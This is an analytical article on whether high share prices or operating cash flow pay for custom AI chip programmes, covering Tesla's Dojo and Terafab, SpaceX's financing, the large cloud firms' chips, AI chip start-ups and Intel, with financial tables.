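After 2002, Amazon's business paid for its investments. People often cite 2014, when Amazon lost $241 million, as proof of its shareholders' tolerance, but its operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash that year, more than the $4.9 billion it spent on property and equipment. Shareholders were accepting low profits, which is easier than providing new money. They could not fully judge the spending, because much of it had gone to the cloud business, whose results Amazon did not publish separately until April 2015. Those results showed a profit, and Amazon's shares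 rose 14% in a day.

Alphabet's shareholders were less forgiving in October 2026. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reported that cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but total revenue was slightly below forecasts and the company expected capital expenditure to rise significantly again in 2027. Slower growth in search advertising also worried investors, so the spending may explain only part of the fall in the shares. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought the cloud results made a real case that Alphabet could take the lead in AI from Microsoft. He saw the problem as "everything else", above all the search business, which still earned most of the money.

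## Did Tesla's share price pay for Dojo, and is it paying for Terafab?

Investors value Tesla at more than 350 times its yearly profit, but the company didn't need a high share price to pay for Dojo, because it could afford the project from the cash its business brought in. Terafab is much larger, and SpaceX, which is due to build most of it, did need money from new shareholders.

### What happened to Dojo

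Tesla designed Dojo to train the driving software in its cars and, later, the software for its Optimus humanoid robots. The training uses huge amounts of video, and Tesla hoped that a computer built around its own chip would do it more cheaply than one built from general-purpose processors. It presented the chip, the D1, in August 2021. TSMC manufactured the D1, and Tesla combined 25 of the chips in each of the computer's basic modules.

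Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and SpaceX, was surprisingly unenthusiastic about Dojo. In July 2023 he told analysts that Tesla would spend well over $1 billion on it, but said of Nvidia, which sells general-purpose AI processors called GPUs, that "if they could deliver us enough GPUs, we might not need Dojo" (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’*). The previous autumn, he had said he wasn't sure Dojo would turn out better than Nvidia's products.

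Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025 because, Musk said, it made little sense to split its engineers between two very different chip designs. Tesla kept the other line, which includes the AI5 and AI6. These chips are designed mainly to run trained models in cars and robots, but Musk expected them to be good enough for training too. Samsung had agreed in July to make the AI6 in Texas under a $16.5 billion contract. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla would restart work on a third generation of Dojo because the AI5 design was in good shape.

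Nvidia eventually delivered the chips. Tesla's two large training centres in Austin, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2, rely on them and had a combined capacity of more than 205 megawatts by mid-2026, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

### Could Tesla have afforded Dojo with a lower share price?

Tesla sold shares three times in 2020, raising $2.3 billion in February and $5 billion in each of September and December. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) Terafab plans point to inevitable capital raise* says the money went to the Texas car factory and other expansion. The sales came before the D1 chip's debut, so some of the money could have paid for Dojo's early development.

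Tesla no longer needed its share price to fund Dojo by the time of the big spending. Musk planned to spend $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Tesla's operations generated $22.6 billion in cash, and it spent $16.1 billion on capital expenditure. That left $6.5 billion after whatever it spent on Dojo, which its accounts don't list separately. The planned $1 billion was about 4% of the cash from operations.

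Part of that cash flow did depend on the share price, because Tesla pays many of its engineers partly in shares. It recorded $2.9 billion of share-based pay over the same 18 months. If it had paid all of this in cash, it would still have had $3.5 billion left.

Tesla was not short of money when it closed the project either. At the end of June 2025 it held $36.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, or $24.5 billion after subtracting everything it raised in 2020. The one good argument that the valuation paid for Dojo is indirect. Shareholders helped pay for factories in 2020, and the cars from those factories later brought in cash. But that argument applies to almost anything Tesla has done since.

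### How a project can raise the share price before it earns anything

A share price reflects the cash investors expect a firm to generate, so it can rise on the day they hear about a project. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of creating a business worth $100 billion in eight years. At a discount rate of 10%, that chance is worth 0.10 × 100 ÷ 1.10⁸ = $4.7 billion today. Once investors believe this, the firm's valuation should rise by $3.7 billion, even though it has spent nothing and its reported profit is about to fall. If they put the chance at 30%, the valuation should rise by $13 billion, and nobody can show for years which estimate was right.

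In September 2023 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Dojo could add as much as $500 billion to Tesla's value. Vishnoi (2023), in *Tesla’s market value could surge by $500 billion*, reported that the bank raised its share price target from $250 to $400, when analysts' average target was $268. The bank compared Dojo with the cloud business that transformed Amazon. Before the market opened that day, Tesla's shares had risen by up to 6.1% and were on course to add about $46 billion to the company's value. That is 46 times the minimum Tesla planned to spend, but only 9% of the bank's estimate, so most investors evidently didn't accept the estimate in full.

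Much of the value that the estimate attributed to the chip also didn't depend on it. Most of the $500 billion was to come from faster adoption of robotaxis and from network services, which Tesla could pursue with Nvidia's chips, as it later did. Dojo itself added only whatever speed or savings it offered over Nvidia's chips, and Musk had said two months earlier that he might not need Dojo. Readers also had reason to be cautious because Morgan Stanley had advised Musk on his purchase of Twitter.

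The $46 billion rise in Tesla's market value belonged to its shareholders and brought the company no cash. It would have made selling new shares only slightly cheaper, because Tesla was worth about $750 billion before the rise and $800 billion after it. Even if the whole increase was a mistake, selling $1 billion of new shares at the higher price would have gained existing shareholders less than $60 million (46/800 of the $1 billion).

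### What is Terafab, and who is paying for it?

With Terafab, Musk wants to manufacture chips as well as design them. He raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025 and launched it in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI. MBI Deep Dives' *Tesla's Terafab Dream* describes the plan at that stage as a factory costing about $25 billion, using a 2-nanometre process and starting with 100,000 wafers a month. The long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power, which Musk said is about 50 times what all the world's chip factories make now. Intel joined the project in April.

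Processors, memory and packaging normally come from different firms. Terafab is supposed to handle all three on one site, so that engineers can change a design and quickly see whether it works.

The project has since split into two locations. Tesla is building a research factory on its Austin site, which Musk expects to cost about $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month. Production will be in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. SpaceX announced in August that it and Tesla would initially invest $16.8 billion there, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). County officials had earlier given a commitment of $55 billion, which could reach $119 billion if the companies build every phase, according to The Real Deal's *Aggieland gives thumbs up to Terafab tax break* (2026). In the amounts below, each Grimes County figure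 includes the one above it.

| Part of the project | Cost | Who pays | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin research factory | About $3 billion | Tesla | Construction began in April 2026 |
| Grimes County, first investment | $16.8 billion | SpaceX and Tesla, split not disclosed | Ground broken by early December 2026 |
| Grimes County, initial phases | $55 billion | Not settled | County approved a tax break in June 2026 |
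| Grimes County, all phases | $119 billion | Not settled | Depends on later decisions |

These figures fit TechSpot's estimate of $28 billion for a 2-nanometre factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 30,000 wafers a month and $55 billion for about 98,000, close to the 100,000 in the original plan. Memory production and packaging would cost extra, so the $25 billion price from the spring looks far too low for that plan.

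None of the figures is close to the cost of making a terawatt of chips a year. OpenAI's Jalapeño system draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a terawatt would take 800 million such chips. If each wafer yielded 60 of them, Terafab would need to process about 1.1 million wafers a month, at a cost of more than $600 billion by TechSpot's estimate. The calculation is crude because Terafab will make several kinds of chip, but better assumptions would not easily close so large a gap.

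It is also unclear who must pay for the later phases. Musk told analysts in April that SpaceX would handle the first phase of the large factory. Electrek (2026) reported in May that SpaceX's IPO prospectus described only "a general framework" with Tesla. The two companies still had to negotiate schedules and spending for each project, and neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay involved.

A merger would have spared Tesla and SpaceX from having to divide the cost of Terafab. In July, Musk pointed to growing overlap between the companies, "especially with Terafab", according to S&P Global. But *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reported that they ended merger talks on 7 December because the special committees representing them could not agree on valuation and other terms. Tesla's shares fell 8.7% on the news, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares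 fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Musk therefore still runs two companies whose shareholders have opposing interests in Terafab, because SpaceX's shareholders must cover whatever Tesla doesn't pay, or the factory is delayed.

Terafab's timetable is ambitious. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a wider timeline that runs to 2028. The Austin site could produce the test chips, but large-scale production is likely to take longer. TSMC's management told investors in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported the start of work in Grimes County in early December 2026. On TSMC's schedule, that factory would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of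 2031.

### How is Tesla paying for its part?

So far Tesla has funded Terafab as it funded Dojo, with cash from its business. The table shows Tesla's finances, in billions of dollars, before and after its spending began to climb.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 13.3 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 8.9 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 15.4 |
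| Cash left over | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Share-based pay | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Tesla began 2026 expecting capital expenditure of about $20 billion, raised its forecast to more than $25 billion in April, and lowered it to more than $20 billion in October. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, found the cut in the quarterly filing but not in the shareholder letter published the same day. Tesla had spent $13.0 billion by the end of September. This spending covers data centres, car and robot production and much else, so the $3 billion research factory is a small part of it.

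The cash Tesla had left over in the latest year makes its finances look somewhat stronger than they were, because more of its bills were still unpaid. Lambert notes that Tesla had not yet paid $3.7 billion of the equipment and construction costs on its books, $2.0 billion more than a year earlier. Paying that extra $2.0 billion would have cut the leftover cash to about $1.3 billion, less than a third of the $4.3 billion in share-based pay.

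The share price therefore now matters in a way it did not for Dojo. If Tesla had paid its bills sooner and paid its staff entirely in cash, it would have been about $3 billion short over the year. That figure overstates the cash Tesla saved, because some of the recorded pay is Musk's own award, which Tesla is unlikely to have replaced with cash. Tesla also spent $2.0 billion on SpaceX shares in early 2026, so a little of its money may reach Terafab through SpaceX.

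Tesla had warned in its annual report that the higher spending would require "additional funding beyond our operating cash flow". In March, Electrek called a share sale "essentially inevitable" and argued that a company worth $1.5 trillion would be mad not to hold one. Tesla had not held one by the end of June. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that it raised only $468 million by issuing shares, all of it from employees exercising share options and other small issues.

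In September Tesla turned to banks instead, arranging $30 billion of credit from Citi and Wells Fargo, according to *Tesla takes on $30 billion in credit as it approaches unprofitability* (Dow, 2026). A credit line lets a company borrow when it chooses, and the company owes only what it draws. Electrek (2026) reported in April that Tesla had drawn all of a $5.8 billion credit line from Chinese banks while holding $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

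The new lenders don't yet need to rely on Tesla's valuation. If Tesla drew the full $30 billion, its total debt would be about $39 billion, less than the $43.5 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. Its profits offer lenders less protection, because interest at 6% on $30 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, about 40% of Tesla's operating profit in the year to June. Lenders would have to watch the share price more closely if Tesla spent its cash before those profits recovered.

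Tesla's cash and credit could postpone a share sale for years. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July that capital expenditure would grow for the next two or three years, partly because of the chip factory, according to CFO Dive. If Tesla spends $25 billion a year while its operations bring in $18.7 billion, the annual shortfall of $6.3 billion would use up the June cash in about seven years. If Tesla also paid half of the $55 billion for Grimes County over four years, the shortfall would rise to about $13 billion a year and the cash would last a little over three years. The credit lines would add another two. Tesla needs cash to run its business, so it would have to act before the money ran out, but the merger talks ended long before then.

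Tesla's preference for borrowing is odd, given how expensive its shares are. By Stein's reasoning, managers who think their company's shares are overvalued should issue more, even if they have no use for the money. Tesla's managers may think the price is fair or too low. They may also have wanted to avoid a share sale while the two committees were negotiating over Tesla's value.

Investors may not want Tesla to economise. It spent $4.7 billion in the third quarter, when analysts had expected $7.5 billion, and its shares slipped 1.8% in late trading even though revenue and cash flow beat forecasts. An executive at Direxion, which sells funds tied to Tesla, said the lower spending suggested a less "all-in" approach to AI than people expected from Musk, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*. Investors who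 want more spending press managers for it. But a 1.8% fall on a busy day is weak evidence of that pressure, and Tesla had just cut its spending plans anyway.

### What would $20 billion of new shares cost?

If Tesla sold $20 billion of shares at its October valuation of about $1.4 trillion, the buyers would own 1.4% of the company. A car maker with the same profit that traded at eight times its earnings, a multiple chosen to represent a low valuation, would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

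| | Tesla | Car maker at 8 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the latest year | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Valuation before the sale | $1,400 billion | $30 billion |
| Stake the buyers receive | 1.4% | 40% |
| Buyers' portion of that profit | $54 million | $1.5 billion |

A board would find it very hard to give up 40% of a company for one factory, but Tesla would have to sell a stake of only 1.4%, which its shareholders would barely notice. An 8.7% fall in the share price, like the one in December, would raise that stake only to 1.5%. The real advantage behind the popular claim is therefore easier access to money rather than a lower cost of capital.

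The buyers still expect a return. They would pay $20 billion for $54 million of current profit only because they expect Tesla to become far more profitable. For them to earn 10% a year without dividends, Tesla would have to be worth about $2.8 trillion after seven years.

Suppose instead that Tesla is worth $700 billion. The buyers' 1.4% would then be worth $10.1 billion, and existing shareholders would gain $9.9 billion at the buyers' expense. This subsidy would equal more than half of the first investment in Grimes County. But existing shareholders can collect it only if Tesla sells the shares, which it had not done by the end of June.

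Musk's pay may dilute other shareholders far more than selling shares to fund the factory would. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) lists 3,756 million shares in April, but uses only 3,234 million to calculate basic earnings per share for the first quarter. Most of the difference is restricted shares that Tesla has granted to Musk but that he must still earn. The full difference is 14% of Tesla's shares, ten times what the company would have to sell to raise $20 billion.

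### How is SpaceX paying?

SpaceX needed new money much sooner. Its cash fell from $24.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.9 billion three months later, and it had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that pace, the cash would have run out in less than six months. Capital expenditure in the quarter was $10.1 billion, including $7.7 billion for AI. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

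Most of that business came from xAI, which SpaceX bought with shares in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX paid no cash, but it took on a business that would need a great deal of it. Neither company had a public share price at the time, and Musk controlled both, so the valuations were not set by open trading. When Tesla and SpaceX later negotiated through separate committees, they failed to agree on a price.

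SpaceX then listed its shares in June and raised about $75 billion, which is the strongest evidence that share prices are paying for Terafab. SpaceX was close to being an equity-dependent firm, one that must sell shares to pay for its next investment, and the listing raised more than four times the first $16.8 billion for Grimes County. Even at February's valuation of $1.25 trillion, new shareholders would have received less than 6% of the company for their $75 billion, compared with 37.5% at a tenth of that valuation.

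Investors also heard about Terafab before they bought SpaceX shares. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the prospectus described a project that the partners could abandon, but three days before the offering Musk called it essential because there would otherwise not be enough chips. The paper adds that SpaceX never stated how much money its plans would need. It is impossible to tell how much of the valuation came from Terafab, since buyers were also paying for rockets and for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service.

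An Investing.com analyst told Reuters in October that SpaceX was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, the $75 billion from its listing would last less than two quarters. That month SpaceX also completed a $40 billion financing to buy AI chips, according to the German report *SpaceX schließt 40-Milliarden-Dollar-Finanzierung ab* (2026). The financing is more than twice the first investment in Grimes County, and it pays for chips that other companies make.

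This leaves the production factory exposed to financing risk. SpaceX raised its money early, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model implies it should, but did not reserve the money for Terafab. By the time the later phases need funding, SpaceX may have spent the money on other AI projects and need to raise more. If AI shares have fallen by then, it could find it hard to continue even if the factory is going well.

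### Is the factory worth the money?

Supporters argue that Tesla and SpaceX will not be able to buy enough chips at any price. SpaceX expects the two companies together to need more than a terawatt of chips, well above what the world makes now. Musk told analysts in April that Tesla would be "hitting a wall" without its own production, and that memory was an even bigger problem than processors. He denied that Terafab was meant to pressure suppliers. TSMC itself has complained that demand exceeds what it can make, which supports part of the argument about a shortage.

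If supporters are right, the factory is worth much more than the margin it saves on each chip, because Tesla earns nothing from a robotaxi or robot it can't finish for lack of a chip. Suppose Tesla makes $5,000 of profit on a robot after buying its chip from a supplier for $1,000, and the factory can make the same chip for $700. If suppliers have plenty of chips, the factory saves Tesla $300 per robot. If Tesla couldn't build the robot without the factory's chip, the factory is worth $5,300 per robot.

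But Musk's companies would need a terawatt if his plans for robots, robotaxis and data centres in space all succeeded, so the predicted shortage partly depends on their success. If those plans go slowly, existing suppliers may be able to meet the demand. They also have until about 2030 to expand before a Grimes County factory could reach full output. Terafab would need much of the same scarce manufacturing equipment as existing suppliers, so it could add less to the world's supply than its size suggests.

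Critics stress that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has ever run a chip factory. Electrek notes that Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, cost about $17 billion, and that Samsung had decades of experience. Intel's involvement weakens this objection, if Intel stays. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX warned investors that Terafab might not meet its goals "within the expected timeframes, or at all", and that SpaceX expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from others. MBI Deep Dives welcomes Musk's attempt but considers the project a long shot. Musk also considers some of the new production methods he wants to test to be long shots.

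The research factory is the easiest part of the plan to defend. It costs about $3 billion, which Tesla can pay from cash, and it lets the companies find out whether they can make chips before they spend much more. But they have now begun building the production factory at the same time, which removes much of this advantage.

Shareholders in a company as valuable as Tesla have less reason to worry about dilution, which critics also object to, than about the factory wasting the money. Waste would hurt them almost equally whether Tesla raised the money from new shareholders, borrowed it or used its own cash.

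Cheap capital could make up for only a modest amount of waste. Suppose the average dollar of the first $16.8 billion is spent four years before the factory is fully productive. At a cost of capital of 10%, the factory must be worth $24.6 billion by then to break even. At 6%, it must be worth $21.2 billion. The lower rate therefore reduces the break-even value by $3.4 billion. A construction overrun of about 16% would cancel that saving, since the extra money would also have to earn 6% a year.

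## How many AI chip programmes are paid for by profits instead?

Firms paid for six of ten well-known custom AI chip programmes with cash from their existing business, and investors paid for the other four. The six include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, the two most widely used, which is good evidence that AI chips don't depend on high share prices. The six also include Intel's AI chips and Tesla's Dojo, which did not succeed even though both firms had plenty of cash.

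The case that profits fund a chip programme is strongest when the firm is buying back its own shares, because it is returning money to shareholders instead of raising it from them. It can pay for a $1 billion chip design by spending $1 billion less on buybacks. A high share price helps such a firm only indirectly, by making buybacks less attractive than spending on the chip.

### Where the large cloud firms found the money

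The table shows each firm's finances around the time it started designing AI chips, in billions of dollars, taken from annual accounts.

| | Year of the figures | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Share buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPU) | 2013 | 18.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 2014 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Microsoft (Maia) | Year to June 2019 | 52.2 | 13.9 | 19.5 |
| Meta (MTIA) | 2020 | 38.7 | 15.1 | 6.3 |

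All four firms had spare cash, but only Microsoft and Meta were buying back shares, so the argument needs some correction. Google's parent company announced its first buyback in October 2015, when the TPU was already in use. Amazon made no profit in 2014, but it had $1.9 billion in cash left after capital expenditure. That was more than five times the roughly $350 million it reportedly paid in January 2015 for Annapurna Labs, the Israeli firm whose engineers went on to design Trainium.

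Google also developed its TPU (tensor processing unit) much faster than the long programmes that benefit most from a low cost of capital. In 2013, Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the computing in its data centres. They had a chip running in the data centres about 15 months after starting the design. The first version could only run models that had already been trained, and Google needed a second version, in 2017, to train them.

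Google now sells complete TPU systems to other companies. These sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter of 2026, when Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Selling hardware ties up cash in a new way, as inventory. Rijo reported that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but TPU systems awaiting sale are probably a large part of it.

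Trainium took longer to find users. Amazon announced it in December 2020 and began renting it out in 2022. In 2023, customers used Trainium only 0.5% as much as Nvidia's chips on Amazon's cloud, according to an internal document that Business Insider described in 2024. Customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, have since risen more than twentyfold in a year, and Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

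Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year. Even if only a tenth of them were Amazon's own Trainium chips, that would be about 225,000 a year, more than the 50,000 to 100,000 at which a saving of $10,000 per chip pays for a design.

Microsoft and Meta started with more money but have achieved less. The Information reported that Microsoft began work on its Maia chip in 2019. Microsoft presented the first version in November 2023 and the second in January 2026, after a delay that The Information attributed partly to design changes and staff departures. Meta scrapped its first plan to deploy an inference chip in 2022. It now uses its MTIA chips mainly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Shan and colleagues judged in August 2026 that neither programme had yet succeeded.

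Microsoft has a strong incentive to get Maia right, and a lack of money has evidently not held the chip back. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026, about three-quarters of it on short-lived equipment such as processors, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). If Maia could replace a tenth of that equipment at 30% lower cost, Microsoft would save about $1 billion a quarter, enough to pay for a complete design programme.

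Valuations also support these chips indirectly, through the customers who rent them. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, a month after raising $13 billion from investors who valued it at $183 billion. It is also one of the largest users of Amazon's Trainium. Google and Amazon could pay for their chip designs from profits, but part of the demand that makes those designs worthwhile comes from AI developers that need investors' money to rent the chips.

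### When Meta's share price collapsed

Meta's shares lost 64% of their value in 2022, which gives a rough test of whether its chip programme depended on its valuation. Meta abandoned its planned inference chip that year, but Reuters reported that the chip had done badly in a small trial and that Meta then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's processors. Those orders, and the roughly $28 billion Meta spent on buybacks in 2022, suggest that it was not short of money. It kept designing chips and presented MTIA in May 2023.

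The lower share price still put pressure on managers. In an open letter in October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter urged Meta to cut its capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year. Meta spent $28 billion in 2023, down from $32 billion the year before. It was also redesigning its data centres, so the letter may explain little of the cut. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and managers without that protection might have cut spending more.

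### Has spending outgrown cash flow?

In 2026 three of the four firms began spending more than their operations brought in. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

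Amazon has the largest gap between what it spends and the cash its operations bring in, though a year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, including on robots and satellites as well as data centres. Its shares fell 7% in late trading after the October results. Jassy says Amazon can afford the plan. The company also spent more than its operations brought in during 2021 and 2022, and returned to a surplus in 2023 mainly because its operations brought in much more cash.

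Lenders have covered part of the gap. Amazon raised $15 billion in November 2025 in its first large dollar bond sale in three years. Unlike Alphabet, it had no buybacks to cut, because it had not spent a substantial sum on them since 2022.

Alphabet's underlying business did better than its quarterly cash flow suggests. Operating profit rose 30%, but cash from operations fell 13%, mainly because inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items tied up cash. Rijo calculates that these items reduced cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier, more than twice the shortfall. Over twelve months Alphabet still had $19.7 billion left after capital expenditure, 73% less than the year before.

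Spending is still rising, however. To meet its 2026 plan, Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its cash from operations would have to rise by about half from the third quarter to cover even the lower figure. It also has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to Rijo. That is about six times the cash its operations brought in over the past year.

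Meta had $10.6 billion in cash left over in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That amount fell in the more recent quarter, which includes a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Meta will pay the settlement over about a decade, so it probably explains little of the fall. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 and says high investment will continue after that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

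Microsoft is the exception. It still had cash left after capital expenditure and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares in June, breaking a record that Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, had set in 2010 (Dina, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares, the most in its history (Almazora, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, 2026). It launched about $35 billion of this immediately, but had not agreed terms for the other $60 billion and did not expect to start selling those shares before 2027 (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion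 More*, 2026).

Forward sales account for $22.5 billion of the first $35 billion, according to Meta. In a forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them immediately. The company delivers new shares later and receives roughly the price fixed at the start, even if its share price has halved by then. Meta can therefore secure a high share price before it needs the money, which reduces its financing risk.

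The other $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). These would let Zuckerberg keep 60.6% of the vote (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). He can then sell a large part of the company's future profits without losing control, so dilution is less of a limit on how much Meta raises.

Alphabet and Meta are closer to depending on equity than they were, but they don't yet depend on it, because both can still borrow and both could slow their spending. Their chip designs don't depend on the new shareholders either, since a $1 billion design is less than 1% of Meta's capital expenditure for 2026. Shareholders are helping to pay for the data centres and the chips in them, most of which other companies designed.

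### Four programmes that needed investors

Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore all began designing AI chips around 2016 with no other business to support them. All three raised money at high valuations in 2020 or 2021, before start-up funding became scarce in 2022.

Graphcore, a British company, raised $222 million in December 2020 at a valuation of about $2.8 billion. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. It warned that it might not survive without new money, and it cut its staff by a fifth. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, bought it in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in.

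Graphcore is only a partial example of financing risk, because investors had good reason to doubt a chip that hardly anyone bought. But its work continued after SoftBank bought the company. Graphcore started hiring again and announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years.

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, raised $250 million in November 2021 at a valuation of more than $4 billion. It got through the lean years largely because of one customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, which provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. Investors returned once customers had shown that they wanted the product. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and another $1 billion in February 2026 at $23 billion, soon after OpenAI had agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing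 from it.

Investors paid to develop Groq's chip, but Nvidia's profits paid for much of what came next. Groq raised $300 million in 2021 at a valuation of about $1 billion. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had helped design Google's first TPU, later told Forbes that the company had nearly failed several times. In September 2025 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion. Three months later Nvidia licensed its technology and hired Ross and other leaders, in a deal that CNBC valued at $20 billion, or about two months of Nvidia's profit at the time.

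OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best example of a custom chip funded by a high valuation. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when it hired the chip team in mid-2024. That October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, which gave the new investors 4.2% of the company. At that valuation, funding a $1 billion chip programme meant selling about 0.6% of the company. At a tenth of the valuation, it would have meant selling 6.4%, which the owners might still have accepted for a chip they needed, but less easily.

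Producing the chips costs much more than designing them and is harder to finance. OpenAI's order with Broadcom reportedly ran into an $18 billion financing problem. At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, $18 billion would have bought more than a tenth of the company. By March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, so the same sum would have bought about 2%. OpenAI has not yet had to fund Jalapeño during a fall in its valuation, so nobody knows how a fall would affect the programme.

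### Intel before and after its money ran short

Intel made profits and bought back shares, but its AI chips still failed. It bought the AI chip companies Nervana in 2016, for a reported $400 million, and Habana Labs in 2019, for $2 billion. Within weeks of buying Habana, it dropped Nervana's designs. Habana's Gaudi chips missed a modest sales target of $500 million in 2024, and in January 2025 Intel cancelled the launch of their planned successor. Intel spent about $38 billion on buybacks between 2018 and 2020, roughly sixteen times what it had paid for the two companies.

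By 2024 Intel's operations no longer brought in enough cash to pay for its factories and equipment. They brought in $8.3 billion that year, while the company spent about $24 billion. In August and September 2025 it agreed to sell new shares to three buyers.

| Buyer | Amount | Price per share | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $8.9 billion | $20.47 | 433 million |
| SoftBank | $2.0 billion | $23.00 | 87 million |
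| Nvidia | $5.0 billion | $23.28 | 215 million |

The government paid about 17% less than the market price for its stake in Intel. The $8.9 billion came from grants and a defence programme that it had already awarded to Intel, so most of it was not new money. In effect, Intel gave up a tenth of the company to receive the money sooner and with fewer conditions.

Intel's shares traded at about $37 at the end of 2025. At that price, Intel could have raised the same $15.9 billion by issuing 430 million shares instead of 735 million, and existing shareholders would have kept 91% of the company instead of 86%. But Intel could not have just waited for the higher price, because the three investments were part of the reason the price rose.

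A higher share price also meant Intel could afford to reverse a sale it had made when money was short. In 2024 it had sold 49% of an Irish factory to the investment firm Apollo for $11.2 billion. In April 2026, with its shares higher still, it agreed to buy the stake back for $14.2 billion, using cash and new debt.

### Ten programmes side by side

The valuations below date from around the start of each programme or, for the three start-ups, from the funding round before money became scarce.

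| Firm and chip | Main source of money | Valuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | Cash from advertising | $375 billion, 29 times profit | In use since 2015, now also sold to others |
| Amazon, Trainium | Cash from retail and cloud | $145 billion, no profit | Slow start, now in heavy demand |
| Microsoft, Maia | Cash from software | $1 trillion, 26 times profit | In use, but late |
| Meta, MTIA | Cash from advertising | $780 billion, 27 times profit | In use for some tasks after an early failure |
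| Intel, Nervana and Gaudi | Cash from processors | $260 billion, 12 times profit | Nervana dropped, Gaudi sold poorly |
| Tesla, Dojo | Cash from cars | About $750 billion in 2023 | Closed in 2025, restart announced in 2026 |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | Investors | $157 billion, no profit | Works, with mass production still ahead |
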